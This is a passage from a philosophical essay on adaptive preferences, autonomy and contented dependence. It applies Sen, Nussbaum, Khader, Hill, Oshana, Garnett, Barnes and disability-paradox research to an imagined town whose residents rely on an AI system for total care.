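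Dale Dorsey argues that appealing to adaptation adds nothing to what a theory of well-being already explains about these cases. If health is good for people whatever they think of it, the villagers were badly off, and we don't need to ask how they came to be satisfied. If well-being is getting what one wants, we have to decide which wants count, and we could do that without calling any of them adaptive.

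This seems right as an account of what is bad for people, and Sen and Nussbaum could accept most of it. But we can still use the idea of adaptation to decide when to distrust a satisfaction survey, which matters a great deal to a health ministry that has only surveys to go on. The idea also helps explain how a bad arrangement survives, as in the bargaining example, where the wife gets one unit less food because of how she sees her own interest. The council that kept the fox out of the vineyard needs to know whether the exclusion produced his indifference, and it can't learn that from a theory of well-being.

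But moving away from history means that Sen and Nussbaum have to rely on some view of what people need, whereas Elster could criticise the fox's preference without saying what is good for foxes. The villagers are an easy case, since hardly anyone denies that people need clean water. It is much more controversial to say that people need to run their own households.

### Making the best of bad options

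The philosopher H. E. Baber thinks that women like these are making the best of the options they have and haven't changed what they want. Jayamma takes the kiln's wage because the alternative is no wage, and she would take equal pay at once if anybody offered it. On this view, a preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another, so she can prefer equal pay without longing for it. In her full ranking, which includes options she doesn't have, equal pay is above her current wage. Someone who wants to satisfy preferences therefore has good reason to raise her wage, and her case is no objection to utilitarianism.

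This reading is convincing for Jayamma and fairly good for Vasanti, who always thought that the abuse was bad. It is less convincing for the women near Mahabubnagar, who didn't believe that anything was wrong with their health. Baber could answer that they would have chosen clean water as soon as someone explained what it does. She may be right, but she would then be relying on what they would prefer with better information rather than on their existing preferences. Sen cites another awkward case, from the sociologist Maria Mies. The lace makers of Narsapur sold to a world market, but they worked at home and came to regard lace-making as a spare-time activity rather than real work, so they couldn't bargain for a fair wage. A lace maker who thinks this has misjudged what her labour is worth, so she isn't just knowingly choosing the least bad option.

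When Ben says he prefers things as they are, he might be comparing total care with living outside without the skills he has lost. Given Baber's point, it would be better to ask him and the other residents of the imagined town to compare total care with living outside after a year of free training. If Ben would prefer living outside after the training, he is in Jayamma's position, making the best of what he has, and we learn very little from his contentment with total care. If he would still prefer total care, Baber's explanation doesn't apply to him.

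### Who decides what people need?

Critics of this approach ask what right a philosopher has to tell women that their preferences are defective, and opponents often call feminists totalitarian for criticising what women want. Nussbaum answers that the idea of deformed preferences has a long liberal history, including Mill's writing on the sexes, and that tradition and intimidation can weaken even people's desire for freedom. Refusing to criticise existing preferences may therefore protect whoever did the intimidating. She also argues that the political goal is capability, not functioning, so a state can guarantee the opportunity to vote or work without forcing anybody to use it.

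That removes much of the worry but not all of it. Guaranteeing a capability costs money and changes how people live, including people who liked things as they were. Nussbaum admits, too, that her idea of practical reason is normative. It emphasises critical reflection, which in many actual lives plays no such role. A contented person who has never reflected on her way of life might reasonably ask why reflection is on the list at all. (It would be a further step to have an AI serve such a list in place of people's expressed wishes.)

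Serene Khader tries to keep an objective standard while giving the people concerned a larger role. On her definition, which LibreTexts takes from her book of 2011, a preference is adaptive if it meets three conditions:

- it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing;
- she formed it under conditions that were not good for her basic flourishing;
- we don't think she would have formed it under conditions that were.

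Khader intends basic flourishing to be a fairly vague and undemanding standard, because people from different cultures agree more about the basics of a good life than about its finer points. Her definition doesn't require the person to be unaware of the process or to have once wanted something else, so it can cover Chloe as well as the fox. It doesn't cover every bad preference, though. If a well-fed, well-informed adult takes up a ruinous hobby, his preference is unwise but not adaptive, because it didn't form in the way the definition requires.

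Khader also lists mistakes outsiders tend to make. They may blame a woman's psychology for what is actually a shortage of options, which is close to Baber's complaint. They may fail to see that she is trading one part of her well-being for another. Or they may not recognise forms of flourishing unfamiliar to their own class or culture. So a development worker who suspects that a group's preferences are adaptive should first talk with its members to find out how those preferences affect their basic flourishing. If the suspicion holds up, the worker and the group look together for a strategy for change. Ina Conradie worked in a similar way with women in a South African township.

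Deliberating with people guards against an outsider's mistakes better than a checklist would, because a woman can explain a trade-off that nobody else had noticed, but it can't settle every disagreement. Suppose visitors discuss total care with Chloe for a month, and she understands all their worries but still thinks planning her own days would be a chore. The visitors come from places where people admire self-reliance, so they might be failing to recognise an unfamiliar form of flourishing, as many disabled people who live well with a great deal of help would suspect. But Chloe has lived nowhere else and may not know what she is turning down.

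Khader's definition doesn't settle the choice between them either. Whether Chloe's preference meets the conditions about flourishing depends on whether managing one's own life is part of basic flourishing, which is the point in dispute. The remaining condition is too easy to meet, because people usually come to like whatever they grew up with. Chloe might well have preferred independence if she had grown up outside the town, just as someone from outside might have preferred total care if they had grown up in it.

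### What total care supplies and what it removes

Total care does very well on much of Nussbaum's list. The table assumes that the system is competent and well-meaning.

| Capability | Under total care |
|---|---|
| Life; bodily health | Supplied, probably better than most people could manage for themselves |
| Bodily integrity | Safety from violence supplied; freedom to move about depends on whether people can leave |
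| Senses, imagination and thought | Supplied if residents get a full education |
| Emotions; affiliation | Company supplied, though residents have fewer occasions to look after one another |
| Other species; play | Supplied, with plenty of free time |
| Practical reason (forming a view of a good life and planning one's own) | Largely unused, and at risk of being lost |
| Control over one's environment (taking part in politics, holding property, seeking work) | Removed wherever the system or the town's rules decide instead |

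The losses are mostly in the last two rows, and Ana's case is the clearest. A rule stops her from running a business, so she lacks some control over her environment, however little she now minds. This approach lets us recognize that loss without asking whether her indifference is sour grapes.

In Nussbaum's view, the gains in the other rows can't make up for this. She treats the capabilities as separate entitlements, each with a minimum level, so a government can't compensate for a shortfall in one by providing more of another. For example, a government that provides excellent hospitals must still hold elections. But this is a claim about what a society owes its members, and it leaves open whether a resident who has lost some control might still have a good life on the whole.

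Sen leaves more room for compensation. He regards functionings and capabilities as diverse things that somebody has to evaluate, and he proposes no fixed list, so in principle a great deal of health and security could outweigh a modest loss of control. But the result depends on who does the evaluating, and residents who do it themselves may give control little weight because they have learned to live without it. LibreTexts notes this weakness in any capability theory that lets people choose its dimensions democratically, since a group with low aspirations may leave out whatever it has stopped hoping for.

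Sen also distinguishes a person's well-being from her agency, which is her pursuit of goals she values, whether or not they benefit her. He warns against seeing women as "patients" to be helped and not as agents. Part of his reason is practical, since women who earn money outside the home seem to fare better within it. Zarina Bhatty studied women who made cheap cigarettes in Allahabad and found that most had more money to spend and more say in how to spend it. This practical argument is much weaker in a town where a reliable system already provides everyone with food, safety and medical care. The case for agency there depends mainly on whether agency is valuable apart from its benefits. Sen thinks it is, but his examples of hungry and overworked women don't test this, because more control would also have brought those women more food and rest.

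*Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* distinguishes adapting the means of achieving well-being from adapting its ends, which may help clarify what a resident has adapted to. A resident who still wants to raise her children in her own way, and is happy for the system to do the laundry, has changed only the means. She has given up an end if she no longer cares how the children grow up as long as somebody raises them. Most people would find the second change far more troubling, even if the system raised the children well.

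Nussbaum's list does not rule out letting an AI do one's cooking and planning. A resident who could cook, plan, vote, own property and leave would have the relevant capabilities and be choosing not to use them, like the woman who fasts. Dev's preference for total care is a choice of this kind. A town full of people like him might satisfy the whole list.

But practical reason, unlike the food available to the fasting woman, deteriorates when people don't use it. Ben declined to manage his own affairs until he no longer could, though no single refusal deprived him of the capability. Nussbaum calls a developed ability an internal capability, and that ability together with the circumstances for using it a combined capability. Ana lacked only the combined capability when the town refused her, while Ben has lost the internal one as well.

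So a town that wants to protect this capability has to do more than leave residents free to use it. They need practice at deciding things, so the capability will last only if some of the functioning happens. Forcing practice on adults who don't want it would bring back the paternalism that the distinction between capability and functioning was supposed to avoid. A milder remedy is to offer training to anyone who asks. That would suit Ben if he came to regret what he had lost, but he may never ask.

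Chloe's case was easier when she was a child, since adults decide what children learn anyway. Her teachers could have taught her to cook, keep accounts, find lodgings and argue against a decision of the council. Nussbaum would have little to object to if Chloe had learned all that and then handed everything over to the system. But if nobody taught her, she lacks a central capability, and her contentment doesn't make up for that.

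## Can a person freely choose to give up choosing?

Dev has tried both making his own decisions and leaving them to the AI system, and he has chosen to leave them to the system. Nussbaum's list of capabilities allows this as long as he could take the decisions back, but he might still not be governing his own life while the system decides. Philosophers have argued about a similar case since 1973, when Thomas Hill described a wife who defers to her husband in everything.

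In Hill's example of the deferential wife, a woman buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, and moves to a new city for his job, giving little weight to her own friendships. He doesn't defer to her about other things in return. She tends not to form interests and values of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is happy, and proud to serve him. Looking back on the case in *Self-respect reconsidered*, Hill (2012) describes servile people as failing to appreciate their equal basic rights, either because they don't know they have them or because they value them too little. That is a moral criticism, and philosophers disagree about whether it also shows that she lacks autonomy.

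In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett supposes that nobody threatens the deferential wife in Hill's example and that she has decent alternatives, so that the question is about her and not her circumstances. He admits that this is unrealistic. Most women who commit themselves to unequal relationships are probably making the best of bad options, and their problem is their circumstances, as it is for someone facing a mugger. Hill's wife would defer even if she had excellent options, because she thinks it is the right way to live.

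In Marina Oshana's case of the voluntary slave, a man sells himself to a master, knowing what slavery involves and under no pressure, and never regrets it. The wife in Hill's example could disobey if she changed her mind, but the slave could not. Oshana denies that he is autonomous once he is a slave, however freely he became one.

### Mill on selling oneself

John Stuart Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not enforce a contract in which a person sells himself into slavery. We normally let a man dispose of his own life out of respect for his liberty, and his choosing something is evidence that he finds it desirable or at least bearable. But by selling himself he gives up every later use of that liberty, so enforcing the contract would defeat the purpose for which we respect his choices.

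Mill's objection to a man selling himself into slavery doesn't depend on the man being desperate or confused. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Mill says a passer-by may pull someone back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. This doesn't really infringe his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". The slave, by contrast, knows what he is getting and wants it. Mill objects to holding him to the bargain later, when he may want something else. If he still wants to obey, he can do so without a contract.

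Mill's argument therefore gives the town no reason to stop Dev from handing over his affairs, as long as nobody forces him to keep to the arrangement. But a person can lose the ability to go back even if no court holds him to his choice, as Ben did when he lost his skills. Applying Mill's argument to habits that have the same effect as a contract is a further step. The bridge passage suggests he might have said that we should warn a competent adult about a harm that is possible but not certain, and then let him decide. Someone should certainly have warned Ben while he could still act on the warning.

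### Endorsing one's own deference

On a procedural account, a choice is autonomous if the person formed or endorsed it in the right way, whatever the choice is. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin developed the best-known versions in the 1970s. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, they wanted to work out which decisions deserve protection from interference by others. Their answer depends on what people want their own desires to be. If a man spends the evening drinking while wishing that his desire to drink didn't move him, he isn't governing himself. If he is content to be someone who wants a drink, he is acting on a desire he endorses.

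The deferential wife in Hill's example wants to wear the dress her husband likes, and she also wants to be a woman who wants what he wants. She has no reservations about either desire, so she is autonomous on Frankfurt's account.

One difficulty is that her higher-order desire seems to need its own endorsement, which would need another, and so on. Frankfurt replies that the series can end when a person commits herself without reservation and sees no reason to deliberate further. But a hypnotist could plant the desire, the endorsement and the lack of reservations all at once.

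Marilyn Friedman objected that oppression can do much the same. The theory treats a person's higher-order desires as representing her true self, but those desires have causes too, and a society that trains women to obey can also train them to approve of obeying. In Friedman's example of a woman who doesn't want to wash the dishes and wishes she were free of that reluctance, the reluctance may be more her own than the wish. Friedman proposed in 1986 that desires of different orders should be integrated, with no order automatically taking priority.

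Friedman accepts that a person can choose subservience autonomously. In later work, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she considers a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage. Coercive conditions make the woman's reflections a less reliable guide to what she cares about, but she may still really care about those beliefs. If she does, her preference meets Friedman's threshold for autonomy, although she is less autonomous than a woman who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. She may even know that staying will reduce her future autonomy, and value other things more.

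John Christman tries to deal with the hypnotist case by considering how a desire developed. In his early account, a desire is authentic if the person didn't resist its development while attending to the process, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. In his later account, she must be able to reflect on that history without feeling alienated from the desire, that is, without judging against it or reacting badly to it. Most people would feel alienated from a desire if they learned that a hypnotist had given it to them. Christman's view is close to Colburn's concern with covert influence, but Christman's test depends on the person's attitude to the desire's history.

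Suppose the deferential wife in Hill's example learns that her mother praised her whenever she gave way to her brothers. She might be horrified, but if she is grateful, she passes Christman's test. Paul Benson objects that some norms are so deeply ingrained that a person wouldn't have resisted them even if she had watched herself acquire them. The wife's gratitude may come from the same training as her deference.

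The historical test also has trouble with the voluntary slave. There may be nothing wrong with how he came to want to be a slave, and he may be glad of every step that led to it, but he still can't decide where to sleep. The test may also be too strict in other cases. A pianist may love playing but deeply resent the father who forced her to practise, and it would be odd to deny that her love of playing is hers.

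### Content, power and answerability

Substantive accounts hold that some choices or conditions are not autonomous, however a person came to them. Many defenders of these accounts start from what Natalie Stoljar calls the feminist intuition. Martin (2024) explains this in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy* as the intuition that preferences shaped by oppression can't be autonomous. One way to accommodate it is to say that the wife in Hill's example lacks autonomy because she acts on false beliefs about the standing of men and women.

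Garnett thinks this shifts the question from whether someone governs herself to whether she does it well. A country can govern itself badly and still govern itself, and the same may be true of someone who runs her life by false values. Anyone who thinks those values make her less autonomous has to explain how they undermine self-rule.

Oshana's account avoids this objection because it is about power, not values. She holds that people are autonomous if they have actual power and authority over the choices that matter to the direction of their lives. A medieval serf lacked this power, even if he was fond of his lord, because the lord controlled the routine aspects of his life. Oshana says a woman under the Taliban who chooses extreme dependence out of piety also lacks autonomy. But a woman who would like to surrender control of her life and hasn't managed to is still autonomous on Oshana's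 account. Such accounts are relational in a strong sense because they treat a person's social conditions as part of what autonomy is. Stoljar defends a more recent account of this kind, arguing that autonomous people must be able to depart from oppressive norms without loss.

In Andrea Westlund's relational account, autonomy depends instead on being ready to answer for the commitments you act on when other people challenge them. Westlund imagines two fundamentalist women who accept a subordinate position. One engages with her critics' arguments, though they don't convince her, and the other refuses to. On this account, only the first is autonomous. The wife in Hill's example would probably fail this test, because if someone asked why she moved to a new city, her answer would come down to what her husband wanted.

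This account has the advantage of not assuming that all subordinate women have the same psychology, but its standard for autonomy may be too easy to meet. People who have embraced an oppressive norm are often confident and articulate about it, and they can learn to defend the norm through the same upbringing that taught them to accept it. A person's willingness to respond to criticism is better evidence of autonomy if she sometimes changes her mind.

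Garnett offers a different explanation of what Hill's wife lacks. He defines practical deference as a disposition to treat someone else's wanting a thing as an especially weighty reason in itself to bring it about, whatever the thing is. A robbery victim is in a similar position, because she has just as strong a reason to comply if the robber wants her ring instead of her money, or wants her to stand on one leg. Hill's wife treats her husband's wishes this way without any threat. So he rules her to some extent, even though her willingness to be ruled is entirely her own.

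Garnett calls the wife "autonomously nonautonomous". She has second-order autonomy, because she freely chose a deferential life, but she lacks first-order autonomy over many of her decisions. Garnett compares her to a novelist who freely decides to write up someone else's plot, and is less fully the author than if she had made up the story herself. This seems a better description of the wife than simply calling her autonomous or not. It also allows that other people should respect her choice of marriage, even if they think she has lost something by it.

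It is less clear that Dev has lost the same thing. Garnett distinguishes deferring to a person's will from relying on their expertise. Suppose a patient learns that her doctor, who holds a grudge against her, has prescribed one drug while privately believing another would be better for her. If she wants to rely on his expertise, she should take the drug he thinks is better. Similarly, suppose Dev learns that the system recommended one flat because its operators want to fill the building, although it estimates that he would be happier in another. If he takes the flat it estimates to be better for him, he has been using it as an adviser. If he takes the operators' choice just because they prefer it, he is much more like Hill's wife. Even using the system as an adviser could still undermine his autonomy, because Garnett thinks that relying on another's judgment can do so, though he doesn't say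 when.

### People who cope and resist

In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Serene Khader (2020) argues that feminists should reject accounts like Oshana's and Stoljar's, which make decent social conditions part of autonomy itself. She exempts Westlund, whose condition for autonomy is a disposition of the person. Oshana considers two women who endorse being submissive housewives through the same psychological process, but only one lives in a society that lets her leave. On the accounts Khader rejects, the woman who can't leave is less autonomous, although both women have thought equally well about their lives.

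On these accounts, people living under oppression are less autonomous simply because they are oppressed, even if they bargain with the system or fight it. Khader's main example is Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of color, who straightens her hair, spends heavily on clothes and takes care to seem agreeable, which makes her firm more likely to give her good cases and promote her. Khader also cites women in India who veil partly because they live off the income of a shrine whose appeal depends on their visible purity. These women may understand their situation better than anybody who wants to rescue them. Lydia has made a sensible choice from bad options, and it would be a mistake to treat that as a failure to think for herself.

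Calling Lydia less autonomous could also harm her, because autonomy is the usual reason for not overruling people. If oppressed people have less autonomy, their oppressors can claim that these people need someone else to decide for them. Oshana answers that social conditions, not a concept of autonomy, diminish people's autonomy. Catriona Mackenzie divides autonomy into self-governance, self-authorization and self-determination, and puts opportunities under self-determination. She hopes this will let critics point out that a woman lacks opportunities without denying that she can govern herself. Khader replies that Mackenzie would need a further reason for giving self-governance priority, and that we can already talk about opportunities using that word.

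Khader's argument about how to use the word "autonomy" is strong, but it can't show that the voluntary slave controls his life. On Khader's account, his judgment is sound and he lacks nearly every opportunity. Oshana would agree, but would add that a man without opportunities isn't living a self-directed life. Their remaining disagreement is largely about what the concept is for. Oshana wants to use it to describe how much control people have, while Khader wants to use it to protect them from being overruled.

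Khader's warning applies to the town even if its residents aren't oppressed. On Oshana's account they have little autonomy, and someone could use that to justify leaving even more of their decisions to the system. Critics can avoid this by stating what a resident lacks, such as the skills to live elsewhere or a say in the town's rules, while still taking her word about how she wants to live.

### Entering, staying and inheriting

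Suppose a visitor criticises the town and its founders reply that everybody agreed to it. Each founder signed up thirty years ago after a long trial, and some of their old neighbours refused and moved away. That is a good reply if the visitor doubts that the founders entered freely, but it doesn't show that they are free to stay or leave today, or that their agreement binds their children.

Garnett describes a woman who has always dreamt of being a soldier. She freely enlists in wartime and goes to a combat zone, which she can't leave because the army shoots deserters. In his view she still leads a self-directed life in one sense, because military discipline is part of what she wanted. A founder who wanted a life she couldn't leave could say the same. But most people who accept help with their meals, money and plans want the help, and losing the ability to leave is only a side effect. Agreeing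 to the help doesn't automatically mean agreeing to the side effect, particularly if nobody mentioned it.

The founders may also lose the ability to compare staying with leaving, even if they could still leave. Suppose another twenty years pass. Dev remembers that he found living independently tiring, but not what he liked about it. Life outside has changed, so what he does remember is out of date. The system has weighed his options for him for so long that he is out of practice at doing it himself. He could leave, because he has some savings and a cousin who would take him in, but when someone asks, he says he would rather stay.

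This answer is much weaker evidence that total care suits him than his original choice was. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that residents who can still compare total care with the alternatives say they want to stay 95% of the time if total care suits them, and 20% of the time if it doesn't. A visitor who starts out thinking that total care is as likely to suit a resident as not should become about 83% confident that it does when she says she wants to stay. Now suppose that residents who can no longer compare say they want to stay 95% of the time in either case. Hearing one of them say so should leave the visitor's confidence at 50%.

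Dev's original choice can't substitute for a current one. He compared independence with total care when he was younger, healthier, and new to the system, and that comparison doesn't account for any later decline in the system or change in his needs. Staying is a kind of continuing decision for a person who can still compare, because he notices such changes and can reconsider, while a person who can't compare may stay just because he is already there.

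Dev might answer that he foresaw all this and accepted it. Friedman could then say that he ranked his future autonomy below comfort and free time, as he was entitled to do. If he did foresee it, that is a good reason not to say anyone has wronged him. But his foresight doesn't make staying a new choice, just as the soldier's enlistment doesn't make her free to go home.

Dev could address this while he is still able to by agreeing, when he enters, to spend a month of every year living outside and managing for himself. Unlike Ulysses at the mast, he would be committing himself to preserve his ability to choose. He should be able to cancel the arrangement, but if he does so soon after a month outside, he at least knows what he is giving up.

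His choice can't bind Chloe at all, just as a soldier who enlists doesn't enlist her daughter. Parents have authority to make many decisions for a child, but they are supposed to use it for the child's sake, and it runs out as the child grows up. The founders' agreement explains why Chloe lives in the town, but neither that agreement nor her parents' happiness with the arrangement is a reason for her to accept it.

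### Chloe

Chloe never had another preference to give up, and she hasn't given up choosing either, because she never made her own decisions. The accounts differ on whether her liking for total care is autonomous, and several of their answers depend on her education, including whether she learned to run her own affairs and has spent time outside.

| Account | If Chloe can manage alone and has lived outside | If she can't and hasn't |
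|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt and Dworkin | Autonomous if she endorses her wish for care | The same |
| Christman | Autonomous unless her history alienates her from the wish | Doubtful, because she may not be able to reflect on it properly |
| Westlund | Autonomous if she takes up challenges to it | Possibly autonomous, though she has little experience to answer from |
| Oshana | Autonomous only if she can take back the important decisions | Not autonomous |

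Chloe endorses her wish for care without reservation, but this is easy when she has never had a competing desire. The wife in Hill's example presumably had opportunities to feel torn. Frankfurt and Dworkin's account gives too little weight to this difference.

Christman's test comes closer to what matters. Chloe might read the town's history and feel no resentment, but her reaction is informative only if she is capable of objecting. Martin quotes Christman's description of a woman whom oppression has made less autonomous. Other people have denied her an education, punished her for curiosity about other ways of living, and trained her for a single role. If the town did this to Chloe, Christman has good reason to doubt her endorsement.

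The town could have narrowed her outlook without punishing anyone. Martin borrows Joel Anderson and Axel Honneth's example of a man who will find it hard to value being a stay-at-home father if people around him use the phrase as a euphemism for unemployment. If the town's only word for managing alone also means neglect, Chloe will find it hard to see anything attractive in independence. The less educated Chloe might sincerely answer every challenge, in Westlund's sense, using only ideas the town gave her.

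Susan Wolf's case of JoJo is a more extreme example of an inherited outlook. JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, grows up sharing all his father's values. Wolf argues that he isn't free, because his upbringing has destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong. Chloe's values are harmless, but we can still ask whether she could recognise a good reason to live differently, if there were one. Wolf's verdict concerns moral responsibility at least as much as autonomy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so we can't simply apply it to someone who has done nothing wrong.

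If Chloe's preference isn't really hers, the reason can't be that her upbringing gave it to her, since everyone gets their earliest values that way. A girl who grows up on a farm may love farming, though nobody asked her permission before introducing her to it. Garnett makes this point about deference, arguing that people can acquire deferential values from the same parents and teachers, and in the same way, as values that nobody worries about.

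Garnett nevertheless thinks that deliberately raising a child to defer to others is wrong unless something justifies it, because it cuts her off from part of what makes a life her own. He objects to what the upbringing does to her, not to her lack of choice in it. The same approach works for Chloe even if nobody taught her to defer. We can judge her upbringing by whether it left her able to examine it and live differently.

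Ordinary upbringings usually give children some ability to choose another way of life, often without anyone intending it. A child of strict religious parents still learns to cook, handle money and argue with her sisters, and she meets a sceptical uncle or a teacher from another town. These skills and acquaintances will help her if she decides to leave. An AI system that does everything for its residents may never give a child any practical reason to learn such skills, and if it is also her teacher and main companion, she may hear about the outside world from only one source. Many small, close communities have some of these features, so the difference is one of degree. It can still be large enough to matter, because a person with too little skill and knowledge can't seriously consider living any other way.

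So if Chloe can manage alone and has lived outside, her preference for total care is as much her own as the farmer's daughter's love of farming. She didn't choose to have it, but she is now able to reject it and doesn't want to.

Even if she can't manage alone and has never lived outside, she really does like her home, her friends and her free days, and nobody should tell her that these preferences aren't her own. But when she says she prefers total care to independence, she is comparing her life with something she has only heard about. She knows too little about independence for her answer to count as accepting the arrangement on her own behalf, though it is a good enough reason to let her stay at home tomorrow. The town should offer her training and, if she turns it down, offer it again later, since she has little idea yet of what she is refusing.

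## When is contentment with dependence not a defect?

Disabled people have long faced the same kind of doubt that visitors have about Chloe. A woman who needs help to wash, dress and eat says she has a good life, and her visitor politely agrees but thinks she has just got used to a bad one. If such visitors are often wrong, critics of total care may also be wrong about the town.

### The disability paradox

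Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, asked why so many people with serious and lasting disabilities report a good quality of life when most outsiders think their daily lives undesirable. They held semi-structured interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% called their quality of life good or excellent. Both contented and discontented people linked quality of life to good relationships and a balance between body, mind and spirit. According to *The silver linings of Parkinson's disease*, the contented respondents talked about abilities they had kept and new ways of coping, while the discontented ones often mentioned pain and fatigue.

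We can't tell from the figure how many people without disabilities would have said the same, and nearly half of the group gave a less favourable answer. Larger surveys do link disability to lower life satisfaction. For example, *Do psychosocial factors modify the negative association between disability and life satisfaction* (Puvill, Kusumastuti and colleagues, 2019) found this link in data on 66,561 older Europeans living at home, though disabled people differed a great deal from one another. So disability often makes people less satisfied, but outsiders are wrong to assume that it generally makes them miserable.

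The most extreme evidence comes from locked-in syndrome, in which brainstem damage leaves a person conscious but almost completely paralysed. A review by Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, noted that earlier studies had found a better quality of life than carers and relatives assumed. The subtitle of a 2011 survey by Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues describes a "happy majority" and a "miserable minority". But 58% of the people in that survey did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, as Marsh (2019) points out in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*. A person can be happy and refuse resuscitation without contradiction, but the figure is a reason not to read too much into reports of happiness.

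Disabled people rate their lives higher than outsiders expect. One suggested explanation is that they use the scale differently, so that "7 out of 10" means 7 for someone in their position. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* cites research suggesting that this can't be the main explanation. The article also describes a "focusing illusion", in which a healthy person who imagines being paralysed thinks about the stairs and the football but forgets the conversations and films that would stay the same. Healthy people also underestimate how far others adapt.

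*A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the muscle-wasting disease ALS who live with feeding tubes, rejects Albrecht and Devlieger's idea that people weigh good things against bad ones. When asked about their quality of life, these patients name the good things they still experience. They treat their handicaps as facts of life and don't compare the present with the past. Pain and fatigue matter because they get in the way of good experiences. If this is right, a contented answer is good evidence that a person's life contains things worth having, but poor evidence that no other life would contain more of them.

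The way a question is asked also affects the answer. *In the Literature* (2006) reports that doctors studying people treated for complex heart defects heard more optimism in structured interviews than in informal conversation. It recommends long, open-ended interviews over time, along with observations from people close to the patient. The visitors to the imagined town asked each resident one question, the kind of method most likely to produce an optimistic answer.

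### Barnes on begging the question

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that physical disability, by itself, makes a life neither better nor worse. She explains in *Precis of The Minority Body* that this view is compatible with a disability making a particular person's life worse, and with disabilities always involving some harm. For example, a deaf person misses music but may belong to a deaf community she would never otherwise have joined.

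Barnes relies partly on what disabled people say, and her opponents reply that these people have adapted. She answers that this reply is circular. On Nussbaum's account, a preference is adaptive only if limited options have led someone to prefer something worse than what she should prefer. Anyone who calls a disabled woman's contentment adaptive in this sense has therefore already assumed that her life is worse, and can't use that label to dismiss her evidence that it isn't.

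*What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) describes a similar circularity in the support for Nussbaum's list. The list is supposed to rest on agreement among people with reliable preferences, but a preference seems to count as reliable only if it is for things on the list. A woman who says she flourishes without one of the items would then be excluded from the discussion for saying so.

Barnes's argument shows that a critic who doubts that disabled lives are as good as others needs a reason besides the fact that disabled people have adapted. It doesn't show that the lives are equally good. Likewise, in the town, a critic who thinks Dev is badly off has to say what is bad about his life before explaining his contentment. Elster's account avoids this objection, but only because it isn't an account of what is good for anyone.

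Calling people's preferences adaptive can also silence them. Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give someone's word too little credit. Barnes thinks that people commit this injustice when they habitually dismiss contented disabled people as having adapted. It is very hard for a woman to show that she hasn't merely adapted, because the more warmly she defends her life, the better adapted she seems. Town residents could end up in the same position if visitors believed every complaint about the care but took every compliment as proof that it had dulled them.

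Marsh is sympathetic to Barnes but thinks her argument supports some claims much better than others. A disabled person who says she values being disabled is the best authority on that. But if she says she would be no better off without the disability, she is comparing her life with one she may never have had. Someone blind from birth doesn't know what seeing is like. The claim that disabled people in general are no worse off is weaker still, because disabled people disagree about it. The philosopher Eric Steinhart says his disabilities would be bad even without stigma. Ellen Painter Dollar, who has brittle bones, says she doesn't hate her life but does hate her disability. Even a small unhappy minority would lower the average. If nondisabled people rated their lives at 8 on average, and nine in ten disabled people also gave an 8 but the tenth gave a 3, the average for disabled people would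 be 7.5.

Barnes also objects that the appeal to adaptation proves too much, since someone could also use it to dismiss women or gay people who say they are happy as they are. Marsh replies that a sceptic will apply it only where she already believes a condition is bad. That seems right, but it means conceding Barnes's main point, because the sceptic then relies on her prior belief, rather than on adaptation, to dismiss the reports. Marsh's better objection to the sceptic is that everybody adapts. People without disabilities also get used to their losses and stop noticing their advantages, so it is inconsistent to doubt only disabled people's reports. He adds that a sceptic who turns out to be wrong will have hurt and disrespected people, which is a reason to listen more carefully before dismissing them.

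### The Stoic defence

In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey argues that fitting one's desires to what is possible is often wise. He calls this Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, who thought happiness depended on having desires one could fulfil. Someone who wants what she can't get suffers disappointment, fears losing what she has, and neglects desires she could satisfy. She is better off if she stops wanting it, and she can do so without believing anything false.

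Unlike the fox, who decides that the grapes are sour, she concludes only that wanting them does her no good. Breakey also distinguishes adaptation from resignation, in which a person still wants something but has come to think that her wants don't matter. In his view, Vasanti had resigned herself to her husband's abuse but never came to prefer it.

Elster excused people who deliberately plan their characters, but Breakey extends the excuse to more ordinary efforts. A man who burns his old photographs after a divorce and tells himself to get on with things is shaping his desires to some extent. Breakey even includes largely unconscious changes, provided the person is aware at some level that she isn't getting what she wants and has no reason to expect improvement. Ben does not meet this condition if he never noticed that he was losing his skills.

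Donald Bruckner, whose work Breakey draws on, argues that an adaptive preference is rational, whatever its origin, if the person who holds it would endorse it on reflection. Breakey gives a case much like the pianist's, in which a woman loves tennis although her parents forced her to practise, and stopping her from playing would harm her. Other preferences would fail this test. A girl who has learned to place all her hopes in pleasing men might change her mind if she knew what else was open to her and how briefly that kind of admiration lasts.

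### When the appraisal has adapted too

Bruckner's test depends on a person's standards, which may have changed along with her preferences. Suppose Ben gradually comes to value safety above everything else because the town has kept him safe for so long. When he reflects on his wish to stay, he endorses it because staying serves safety very well. Friedman raised the same difficulty about higher-order desires.

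Requiring more information helps, but it is hard to say how much to require. Ben easily passes if any reflection at all is enough, but nobody, including people who live independently, passes if they must fully understand every alternative.

A more useful check is whether people's appraisals are ever negative. Some disabled people are content and others aren't, those in pain tend to be less so, and Dollar can like her life while hating one feature of it. People whose judgment had adjusted to whatever happened to them would not make such distinctions. Everyone in the town, by contrast, gives the same favourable answer. The care may suit them all, those it didn't suit may have moved away, or their answers may no longer depend on what the care is like.

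Visitors could learn more by asking narrower questions. If a resident can name something the system does badly and something people outside do better, we can give her overall approval much more weight. If she can't think of anything, we learn little about her from Bruckner's test.

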